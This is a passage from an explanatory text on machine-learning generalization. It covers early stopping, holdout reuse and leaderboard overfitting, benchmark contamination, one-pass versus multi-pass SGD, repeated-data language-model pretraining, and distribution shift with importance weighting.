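The critical value b_c is 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are. It doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension. If b is below b_c, the built-in penalty is too weak and some finite stopping time is best. If b is b_c or more, the error on new cases falls until the model fits every label. Interpolation with b exactly at b_c achieves the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

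Even when early stopping helps, the gain can be very small. For a kernel with b = 1.9, stopping early helps only when more than 26% of the labels are random, and then by a few tenths of a percentage point. When b is too small, ridge regression with penalty b_c − b (in the same units) reaches the lowest error in the family, which no stopping time reaches.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't claim that deep networks learn a kernel of this kind, and it is an open question how training would produce one. Their experiments compare models from different points in a single training run, so they don't show that overfitting is benign. A network's risk can be lowest at the end of training and still be well above the Bayes risk, as in the tempered cases of Mallinar and colleagues.

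*Grokking* is the clearest case against stopping early. Power and colleagues described it in 2022, in networks that learned tasks with exact rules and no label noise. The networks' accuracy on new cases improved long after their training accuracy had become almost perfect. Anyone who stopped training when the network fitted the sample would have kept a model that predicted new cases badly.

A linear model can show a similar delay. Recall the sample with one example, x = (2, 1) and y = 5, and suppose the true weights are (2, 1). Gradient flow starts from (0, 3), this time with a very small weight-decay penalty of 0.0005 times the sum of squared weights. By time 2, the model fits the example to within about 0.001, but it predicts 3.4 for the new input (0, 1), where the right answer is 1. The remaining error in the weights lies in a direction that doesn't affect the training example, so only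 the weight decay can remove it. The prediction falls to 2.2 by time 700 and to 1.02 by time 5,000, while the training risk stays almost constant. This example shows only that such delays are possible, and the delays in networks that grokked may have had other causes.

### Choosing the stopping time with held-out data

Practitioners can't tell from the training risk when to stop, so they set aside a *validation set*, which they never use for gradient steps. From time to time during training, they save the parameters and measure the model's loss on this set. They then keep the saved model with the lowest validation loss.

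As with the cookbook rule, if a model is fixed without looking at the held-out examples, its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the population risk, provided they come from P. With 10,000 examples, the margin is again about 1.4 percentage points. So although no gradient step uses the population risk, the trainer estimates it and uses that estimate to choose a model.

Selection biases the lowest validation loss downward, as it does the lowest training risk, but the bias is small in a single run. The 100 models saved during the run don't depend on the validation data, so the finite-class bound applies to them. With 10,000 validation examples, all 100 validation error rates are within 2.0 percentage points of their population risks with 95% confidence.

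Validation error becomes a less reliable guide to performance on new data when it shapes the next run. A trainer may change the step size or the architecture after each result and then train again. *Overtuning* happens when continuing this search lowers the validation error but selects settings that do worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) compared validation results with results on separate test sets for several learning algorithms, and found no overtuning in about 60% of the searches. In the remaining 40%, at least part of the apparent improvement was misleading.

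Practitioners therefore keep a *test set* for the final estimate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns that a test set is no longer a true test set once information from it has reached the person building the model. It recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after use.

### How repeated use spoils a held-out set

A simple attack shows how much harm reusing held-out data can do. Suppose a competition hides the labels of 10,000 mangoes, each "good" or "bad", and announces the accuracy of every submission. A contestant submits 1,000 random lists of labels. The best list will typically score about 51.6%, so selection alone gains little. But the contestant can invert every list that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000 lists for each mango. After the inversions, each list agrees with the hidden labels on about 50.4%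 of the mangoes, and combining these slight advantages gives the vote a score of about 60%. On mangoes that weren't used in the scoring, the same vote is right half the time.

The vote is *adaptive*, because it depends on the scores of earlier submissions. For k models fixed in advance, the finite-class bound limits the largest error to order √(ln k/n). With adaptive choices, the largest error can grow like √(k/n), which reaches a constant size once k is comparable to n. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst case is milder when there are many possible labels.

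In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues looked for ways to reuse held-out data safely. In one of their arguments, an analyst who follows a fixed strategy and receives B bits of feedback in total can arrive at no more than 2^B different models, so the finite-class bound applies with 2^B in place of |H|. With 10,000 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.3 points for 10 bits and 6.0 points for 100. A thousand exact scores can carry about 13,000 bits, which raises the margin to 68 points and makes the guarantee almost useless.

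Their *reusable holdout* limits this flow of information. The analyst works freely with the training set but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The algorithm compares each proposed model's average loss on the two sets. If the two averages are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst receives a value with random noise added. The noise keeps the answers from depending much on any single held-out example. This form of stability holds even when many analyses build on one another. The number of questions the algorithm can answer is exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst's models overfit the training set only a limited number of times.

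In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one percentage point, a contestant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. After k submissions, the published best score has an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow like √k.

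*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing this protection with an error of 0.01 requires about a million held-out examples, and notes that a contestant with unlimited accounts can still mount the attack. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified majority attack that works against the Ladder from a single account. In simulations, adding a little random noise to the scores mostly stopped this attack.

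### How much harm reuse has done

Worst-case results describe contestants who try to exploit the scores, but most people try to build better models. Competitions on the platform Kaggle offer a way to measure how much these people overfit in practice. Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, which supplies the scores during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Contestants get no feedback from the private part, so a submission that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it.

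Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores across 120 classification competitions and found little overfitting from reuse. In the largest competition they examined closely, contestants made 35,247 submissions against a public set of 249,344 examples. With that many submissions and two possible labels, the majority attack could raise a random guesser's public accuracy by about 12 points. But the contestants' public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the top 10% of submissions. In other competitions, the top submissions sometimes lost accuracy on the private set, but usually less than one point.

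Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average differences. One had a split that wasn't properly random, and the others had very small test sets, in one case 4,000 recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples. A stricter statistical test often detected gaps larger than chance alone would produce, so they don't rule out mild overfitting. Their evidence is still good reason to think that ordinary model-building causes far less overfitting than the worst case allows.

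*Benchmark contamination* is a different problem, in which test cases enter the training data. The danger is especially clear for language models, because their training text can include web pages that reproduce a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly, but its training text contained 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions with their answers. If the model has memorized those 100, its expected score is 64%. For the memorized questions, the benchmark measures training risk. A larger benchmark with the same share of memorized questions would overstate the model's accuracy by the same amount.

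The Kaggle results are a poor guide to contamination because Kaggle withholds the test labels. The Ladder and the reusable holdout don't address contamination, since they limit what people can learn from scores, while contamination trains the model on the answers. To estimate the population risk, an evaluator needs questions that weren't in the training text, such as ones written after that text was collected.

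## Does training on fresh data minimize population risk directly?

The gradient of the loss on an example that training has not yet used is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. A run that uses each example once therefore moves, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss on new cases from P. For convex problems, this is enough to prove that the population risk ends up close to the lowest attainable, and the proof does not use the training risk.

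### Why an unused example is different

Write ℓ(θ; z) for the loss of the model with parameters θ on example z, and let z_t be the example in step t. The parameters θ_t just before that step depend on the starting point and on the examples z₁ to z_{t−1}. If z_t is a new, independent draw from P, then θ_t carries no information about it. Given θ_t, the example still has distribution P, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_t)\,\big|\,\theta_t\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta_t; z)\big] = \nabla R_P(\theta_t)$$

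(The first equality also swaps a slope and an average, which the usual losses allow.)

Suppose the shopper predicts the same sugar content θ for every mango, with half the squared error as the loss. Mangoes at the market average 10 grams of sugar, which the shopper doesn't know. θ starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and the first mango has 14 grams, so the first step moves θ to 7. The slope of the population risk there is 7 − 10 = −3. A fresh mango with y grams gives a slope of 7 − y, which averages −3 over the market. Reusing the first mango would give 7 − 14 = −7 every time, because θ was computed from that mango's unusually high sugar content. A second step on it would move θ further towards 14.

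The identity therefore fails on later passes. If the computer picks examples at random from a fixed sample, the average gradient is the gradient of the training risk R_S.

By the same reasoning, the loss recorded on each example in one-pass training, just before the model trains on it, is an unbiased estimate of the current model's population risk. The average of these losses over a recent stretch of training works much like the loss on a small held-out set. It is not the final model's training risk, which would require evaluating that model on the old examples.

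An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. A single step may raise the population risk, and for a neural network, following the average direction may lead to a poor local minimum. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so even their average step may not be in the direction that reduces the population risk fastest.

### The guarantee for one pass

For convex losses, a few lines turn the unbiased gradient into a bound on the excess risk. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest population risk in the allowed set, let D be the distance from the starting point to θ*, and let L be the steepest slope of the loss. Write g_t for the gradient on example z_t. After a step of size α, the squared distance to θ* is

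$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2 = \|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 - 2\alpha\, g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) + \alpha^2\|g_t\|^2$$

Adding up n such steps cancels the intermediate distances. Since the final distance can't be negative,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\alpha n} + \frac{\alpha L^2}{2}$$

Everything so far is geometry and holds for any sequence of examples, new or old. Now independence comes in. Because z_t is new, the expected value of g_t·(θ_t − θ*) equals that of ∇R_P(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*). By convexity, the latter is at least the expected excess risk of θ_t. The average of all the parameter settings along the way, θ̄, therefore satisfies

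$$\mathbb{E}[R_P(\bar\theta)] - R_P(\theta^*) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{2\alpha n} + \frac{\alpha L^2}{2} = \frac{DL}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{for } \alpha = \frac{D}{L\sqrt n}$$

With D = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the excess risk over the best allowed model is at most 0.01 on average. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Nemirovski and Yudin showed in 1983 that no method can guarantee a better rate than 1/√n for such problems in general.

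On a second pass over the data, the geometric argument still holds, but the independence step fails because the parameters now depend on z_t. A low average of g_t·(θ_t − θ*) then shows only that the model is doing well on examples it has already trained on.

### Low population risk with high training risk

Since the proof doesn't use the training risk, one-pass SGD might reach a low population risk without fitting its own sample. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023) constructed convex problems where this happens. With the best step size for one pass, the excess population risk falls like 1/√n, while the training risk stays above its minimum by a constant, however large the sample. The sampling gap is negative because the model does worse on its training examples than on new ones.

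In the construction, each example is a very long list of zeros with a few ones, and the loss penalizes weight on any position where the example has a one. The list is so long that, at every step, some positions had a one in all the earlier examples. The loss makes SGD put weight on one of those positions. This weight raises the loss on all the earlier examples. The later examples almost certainly have a zero there, as does a new example from P, so no later gradient removes the weight and the population risk stays low.

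Treating SGD as a form of ERM, with or without an implicit penalty, can't explain this case, because SGD's result has a far higher training risk than other available models. Uniform convergence and stability can't explain it either, since both work by showing that training risk and population risk are close. Koren and colleagues don't claim that real problems look like this. Their proof needs a loss with sharp kinks and a number of weights exponential in the sample size, more than 10^500 for 100 examples. Later work reduced the required number of weights to roughly the number of examples. The construction remains artificial, but it shows that one-pass SGD can succeed without fitting the sample well.

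### What a second pass can do

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked what happens if training simply continues over the same examples. They proved that from the end of the second pass onward, the worst-case excess risk is of order

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T} + \alpha\sqrt{T}$$

where T is the total number of steps. The one-pass bound has α in place of α√T. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, that second term is about 0.01 after one pass and about 1.4 after two, leaving constants aside. In these problems an excess risk of order 1 is about as bad as it can get, so one additional pass can destroy everything the first pass achieved.

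The proof uses a loss in which each example penalizes a random selection of directions in a high-dimensional space. There are so many directions that at least one is not penalized by any example in the sample, although new examples often penalize it. A model whose weights point in that direction has a low training risk but a high population risk. During the first pass, SGD can't move toward that direction because the direction depends on examples SGD hasn't seen yet. By the end of the pass, the weights can encode the whole sample, and another term in the loss then moves them in that direction.

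The order of the examples doesn't matter. Drawing them at random with replacement only delays the damage until about n log n steps, when nearly every example has been drawn at least once.

Smaller steps help, but they require many more passes. The expression above is lowest when α is about T^(−3/4), which gives an excess risk of order T^(−1/4). With 10,000 examples, a trainer would need 10,000 passes with steps of about one millionth to match the one-pass rate.

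This result is a worst case over nonsmooth convex losses, in a space with about 500 times as many dimensions as there are examples. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open what happens when the loss is smooth, and other results show that reusing examples can be harmless or even useful. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) proves that in a convex setting where the procedure is stable, the excess risk of SGD with momentum stays of order 1/√n over arbitrarily many passes, provided the step size shrinks as the number of steps grows.

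In linear regression, one pass can be too few because SGD learns the weak directions slowly. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that, under the step-size schedules it considers, the risk of one-pass SGD can be arbitrarily far above the best achievable rate when the strongest and weakest directions differ enough. With several passes and a suitable schedule, SGD reaches that rate.

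A trainer may thus sensibly give up the advantage of an unbiased gradient to take more steps. How much this helps depends on the problem, and theory offers limited guidance. Fan and Wang (2026) report in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* that researchers understand precisely how one-pass SGD lowers population risk in a broad range of high-dimensional problems, but still largely lack a comparable understanding of repeated passes.

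### A single example that the best model must misfit

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) give a much simpler case, in which a good linear model has to fit its training data badly. The case needs only one training example and no label noise.

In one of their illustrations, a laboratory has 50,001 sensors that all respond to the same quantity, some positively and some negatively. Nobody knows which sensors respond which way, and each reading contains noise with a variance of about 50, much larger than the response. The laboratory takes one set of readings from a reference object whose true value is 1. To measure a new object, it multiplies each sensor's new reading by that sensor's reference reading and averages the products. The noise in the two readings is independent, so the noise products nearly cancel across 50,001 sensors, and the expected squared error is only about 0.05.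 If the laboratory applies this rule to the reference readings themselves, it multiplies each noise value by itself. Those squares average about 50, so the estimate is about 51 instead of 1.

This averaging rule is what a single step of SGD from zero produces, with a suitable step size. In Ranade and Sahai's general form, the inputs have one strong direction with variance γ, which determines the label, and d nuisance directions with variance 1 each. The sensors correspond to γ = 1,000 and d = 50,000. The training example has label 1, and one step of size α gives

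$$\text{training risk} = \big((\gamma+d)\,\alpha - 1\big)^2, \qquad \text{test error} = (\gamma\alpha-1)^2 + d\alpha^2$$

The training risk is zero at α = 1/(γ + d), while the test error is lowest at α = γ/(γ² + d), a step about 49 times as large.

| Model | Prediction on the training example | Training risk | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
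| Best single step | 48.6 | about 2,263 | 0.048 |
| Second step of the same size on the same example | −2,262 | about 5.1 million | about 2,155 |

The exact fit is nearly useless. The nuisance directions supply 98% of its prediction on the training example but contribute nothing reliable to predictions for new cases, so the fit keeps only 2% of the signal. A model that gives the signal its proper weight has to predict far too high a value for its only training example. Ranade and Sahai call this combination *benign misfitting*.

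The last row shows how a second pass can do harm even with a smooth loss. The best step for a new example is about 24 times the largest step that is stable when training repeats the example. Each repetition therefore multiplies the error on that example by about −48, which also raises the test error.

Exact fitting eventually works with enough examples. In the same setting, though, a model that fits 50 examples exactly still has a test error of 0.25, about five times that of a model trained on one example with the best step. For sample sizes in between, one-pass SGD with a large constant step size comes close to the best linear combination of the training inputs.

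Ranade and Sahai acknowledge that their model is a caricature. They fix the training inputs, make the inputs' nuisance parts exactly perpendicular, and draw only the test cases at random, so it is "not an i.i.d. statistical model". They report that the effect persists in a companion paper where training and test data come from the same distribution. The effect depends on restricting the learner to linear predictors and on not knowing the strong direction in advance. Under these conditions, minimizing the training risk would choose the wrong model.

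### From repeated images to repeated text

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) directly compared training real networks on fresh and repeated data. They trained each network twice with the same settings and number of steps, once with 100 passes over 50,000 images and once with a single pass over 5 million. No natural dataset of this kind was large enough, so they used a generative model to create 6 million images resembling CIFAR-10 and labeled them with an accurate classifier.

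They split the test error of the ordinary run in an unusual way:

$$\text{test error with reuse} = \text{test error with fresh data} + \text{the difference between the two}$$

Neither term on the right involves the training risk. The difference between the two runs was small until the ordinary run had almost fitted its sample, defined as reaching 1% training error. Across 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks, the two runs often ended with *soft-errors* (1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label) within 3 percentage points of each other, although one had used 100 times as many distinct images. On this view, a network does well on a limited sample largely because it would learn quickly from unlimited data.

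The difference in test error between the two runs was larger for small samples and without altered copies of the images, and it can be large in linear regression. The test *loss* differed drastically even where the error did not, because the weights keep growing once the network fits its sample, as in the CIFAR-10 run of Soudry and colleagues.

That last finding matters for language models because researchers usually judge them by their loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, has usually made about one pass over a very large corpus. To the extent that the text contains no repeats, the unbiased-gradient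 argument applies to almost the whole run.

The supply of new text is now the constraint on pretraining. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. They and others have therefore studied the effects of training repeatedly on a limited corpus.

### When held-out loss turns up

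In these experiments, the second pass doesn't ruin the model. Held-out loss keeps falling for several epochs, reaches a minimum and then rises. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, followed one small model for 100 epochs. Its held-out loss was lowest, at 4.015, after epoch 16, and later climbed well above its value after a single epoch. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), two models trained on a very small Korean corpus turned after about five epochs, and by epoch 32 their loss had risen by 2.7 to 2.8. An increase of that size means that the typical probability of the correct next token was about 15 times lower. (The experiment ran each model only once.)

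The table compares the epoch with the lowest held-out loss across four studies, with M for million and B for billion.

| Study | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Best epoch | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 134M | 7.4M | 5.3 | fixed recipe |
| *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* | 336M | 7.4M | 4.7 | fixed recipe |
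| Chen and colleagues | 150M | 75M | 16 | weight decay 0.033 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150M | 200M | 16 | weight decay tuned to 0.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4B | 200M | 8 | weight decay tuned to 3.2 |
| Min | 153M | 1B | 40, then 112 | before and after tuning batch size |
| Min | 1.5B | 1B | 8, then 20 | before and after tuning batch size |

The studies differ in text, architecture and step size, so rows from different studies aren't strictly comparable. Within a study, the larger model turns earlier.

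Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula to hundreds of runs, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 epochs. In its simplest version, a model with N parameters that makes R further passes over U distinct tokens has a held-out loss of

$$L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{b}} + c\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

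The first term is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of language, and the second is the loss added by using a model that is too small. The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new, so it falls with every pass. The last term is the damage from repetition. For a model with 300 million parameters, each additional pass raises this term 30 times as much with 200 million distinct tokens as with 6 billion. In the training runs, the damage grew more than proportionally with R, and a fuller version of the formula allows for this.

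Earlier formulas let the value of repeated text fade towards zero but never made it negative. Lovelace and colleagues tested the difference by training the models that each formula recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the formula that ignores repetition called for 700 million parameters and 10 epochs. The fuller version of their own formula called for 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The second model had a *perplexity* of 17.7 against 20.4 for the first. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

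The turning point also depends on what the model has to predict. Diffusion language models learn to restore randomly removed tokens, so what they have to predict changes with each pass over a document. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models have a turning point too. In their fit, doubling the distinct text delays it by about 31%, and doubling the model size brings it forward by about 32%. They estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rises, but this is extrapolated from the fit, not observed in a training run.

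### Weight decay and batch size

Much of the harm in these studies comes from reusing settings that developers chose for a single pass. Kim and colleagues found that with weight decay at 0.1, a common value in pretraining, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs and the step size for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and the loss fell with every increase in model size.

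Other studies find an effect in the same direction. Lovelace and colleagues estimate that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the repetition coefficient c by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that more repetition requires more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.033, so the early and steep rise they observed is less surprising.

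Weight decay also affects how ordinary language models compare with diffusion models. Earlier work had found that diffusion models did better on repeated text when both used a weight decay of 0.1. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With much stronger weight decay, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion model's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are roughly level.

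Smaller batches also help, up to a point. Min trained models on 1 billion distinct tokens and tuned the step size, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best held-out loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model from 3.124 to 2.977. Large batches eventually gave a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss. Min thinks this is probably because the noise in small-batch gradients acts as regularization. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the extra steps led to overfitting. At a batch size of 64, the weight decay that was best after one epoch remained best throughout, so weight decay mattered less with small batches.

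The order of the text also matters. Cutting the documents into new sequences for each epoch and changing how the model stores and penalizes its word representations together moved the best epoch from 20 to 32 for the largest model and from 112 to 240 for the smallest.

These remedies limit how much the weights retain of any one example, which limits how far the gradient on repeated text departs from the gradient of the population risk. An old example is still not independent of the weights. The remedies can also be slow, since small batches require many steps in sequence. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens, would need more than 20 years to get close to its best stopping point.

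### The mixture behind the fresh data

Even when every token is new, the population risk that falls is the risk on a particular distribution, and for a language model the developer largely decides what that is. Lovelace and colleagues describe the usual practice: developers filter web text aggressively, increase the share of selected collections, and add a later stage of training on specialized material. The distribution P is the resulting mixture. If a share p_k of the tokens comes from source k, and R_k is the model's risk on that source, then

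$$R_P(\theta) = \sum_k p_k\, R_k(\theta)$$

Suppose a mixture is 90% general web text and 10% mathematics, and a small change to the weights would lower the loss on web text by 0.01 but raise it on mathematics by 0.05. The change would lower the population risk by 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.004. If the mixture were 20% mathematics, the same change would raise the population risk by 0.002. Gradient steps on fresh data would therefore tend to move the weights in the direction of the change in the first case and against it in the second, even though the loss function and the two sources are the same. A developer who changes the shares partway through training also changes the population risk whose gradient the steps estimate.

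Increasing a small collection's share of the training data usually means repeating it, so a nominally single-pass run may not consist entirely of fresh data. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm from this repetition in models with 34 to 344 million parameters. They kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the other 10% with copies of a smaller pool of documents. For a given total of repeated tokens, the harm was greatest at an intermediate number of copies. The largest model did worst when a pool of about 4.5 million tokens was repeated about 155 times. Repeating a large pool a few times did less harm, and repeating a tiny pool thousands of times generally did less harm too.

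Repetition raised the held-out loss by at most about 4%. But loss falls slowly with more computation, so the largest model in its worst case did only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. The 67% figure relies on a curve fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues consider the peak at intermediate repetition a more robust finding.

Filtering reduces the share of some kinds of text in the training mixture. If a developer removes one kind completely, its share is zero, and the model's loss on it has no weight in the population risk, however much fresh data comes from the remaining sources.

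## What happens when deployment data differ from training data?

Training on fresh data lowers the risk on the developer's mixture P, but users decide which cases the model is used on after deployment. If those cases come from a different distribution Q, a model with low population risk may still have high deployment risk. How closely the two risks are related depends on what changed between P and Q.

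### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution over inputs and labels factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The usual names for shifts refer to the factor that changes.

| Kind of shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | The supermarket sells more soft mangoes, but a mango of a given colour and softness is as likely to be good as before |
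| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | After a poor harvest more mangoes are bad, but good ones and bad ones each look as they always did |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | possibly P(x) | The new variety is still green when ripe, so a green mango is now more likely to be good |

Even a shift that looks mild can more than double the error rate. In the opening example, the shopper's rule misjudged 6% of new mangoes at the Groningen stall and 15% at the supermarket. Label shift alone could produce this difference. Suppose the rule misjudges 2% of good mangoes and 22% of bad ones in both places. If 80% of the stall's mangoes are good, the error rate there is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 22% = 6%. If only 35% of the supermarket's are good, the error rate there is 0.35 × 2% + 0.65 × 22% = 15%.

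Covariate shift works in a similar way. Suppose a car's camera system misclassifies 2% of road scenes by day and 20% by night. On data that are 90% day, its error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8%. For drivers who do half their driving at night, it is 11%. The shift gap is 7.2 percentage points, even though the system's accuracy has not changed for either day or night scenes. A larger test set from P would only estimate the 3.8% more precisely. Reporting day and night error rates separately would reveal the weakness, if someone thought to split the data that way.

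### Importance weighting

If the trainer knows how Q differs from P, examples from P can still yield an estimate of the deployment risk. The method, *importance weighting*, rewrites the average over Q as a weighted average over P:

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell(h(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

The weight w = Q(x,y)/P(x,y) is 5 for a case that is five times as common in deployment as in training. Under covariate shift, P(y given x) is the same in both distributions, so it cancels and the weight is Q(x)/P(x). Under label shift, the weight is Q(y)/P(y).

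For the camera system, day scenes get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and night scenes a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a sample of 9,000 day scenes and 1,000 night scenes, the system makes 180 mistakes by day and 200 by night. With the weights, these count as 100 and 1,000 mistakes, for a total of 1,100, or 11% of 10,000.

The weights can also change which model training selects. Suppose a second system errs on 4% of day scenes and 8% of night scenes. Its error rate on the original mixture is 4.4%, so plain ERM selects the first system, whose rate is 3.8%. With weights that make night scenes count for half the total, the second system's error rate is 6% and the first's is 11%, so weighted ERM selects the second.

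However, this estimate is noisier, because most of the 11% comes from only 1,000 night scenes. Its standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for an estimate from 10,000 scenes drawn from Q.

The trainer also needs to know the weights. Under label shift, unlabelled data from Q can be enough to estimate them. The shopper's rule classifies 98% of good mangoes and 22% of bad ones as good. If it classifies 48.6% of the supermarket's mangoes as good, the share g of good ones there satisfies 0.98g + 0.22(1 − g) = 0.486, so g is 35%. The calculation gives the wrong share if the supermarket sells a different variety, and the unlabelled data may not reveal the mistake.

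Weighting fails for cases that P never produces. If the camera system's data contain no night scenes, P(x) is zero for those scenes and the ratio is undefined. The day scenes show that daytime driving adds 1 point to the deployment risk, but the night half could add anything from 0 to 50 points, so the total is between 1% and 51%. Weighting also fails when a language-model developer has filtered out a kind of text completely, because no weight on the remaining text can replace it.

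### Why the weights can lose their effect

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit every training example, because they determine how much each error adds to the training risk. An exact fit has zero squared loss on every example whatever the weights, so the same exact fits minimize every weighted version of the training risk. For linear models, gradient descent from zero also reaches the same minimum-norm solution under any weighting, because every step stays in the span of the training inputs.

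With the logistic loss on separable data, the weights fade more gradually. Once an example's score s is large, its loss is close to e^(−s), and

$$w\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s-\ln w)}$$

Giving an example a weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering its score by ln 5, or about 1.6. This difference matters a lot early in training. As the scores grow without limit, it becomes negligible, and the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on where the examples lie.

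Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether real networks behave like this. They trained convolutional networks for 1,000 epochs to tell 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those with no weighting. The same pattern appeared in residual networks and in BERT, a language model they trained to recognize paraphrases. In a ten-class test that simulated label shift, weighting helped at first, but the benefit then wore off.

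Weight decay restored some of the effect because it keeps the scores from growing without limit, but dropout did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on weight decay, because the importance weights are supposed to express how Q differs from P, and their influence would then also depend on a penalty that the trainer sets for other reasons. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account based on the implicit bias of gradient descent in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weighting can still matter when training ends after a finite number of steps, because it affects the margin and the balance between the two distributions. So early stopping is one way to keep the weights effective.

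### A bound on the deployment risk

Importance weighting requires exact knowledge of the shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what can be guaranteed with much less, namely labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. For every classifier h in a class H, they proved

$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + \tfrac12\, d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

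The first term is the population risk, which held-out data can estimate.

The second term measures how different the inputs are, as far as classifiers in H can detect. d/2 is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. Disagreement doesn't depend on labels, so d can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, in principle by training a classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart. The harder they are to separate, the smaller d is. Estimating d from m inputs from each distribution adds an error term of order √(v ln m/m), where v is the VC dimension of H.

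The last term is the lowest *combined* risk that any single model in the class achieves on the two distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h\in H}\,\big[R_P(h) + R_Q(h)\big]$$

It contains R_Q, so the trainer can't estimate it without labels from deployment.

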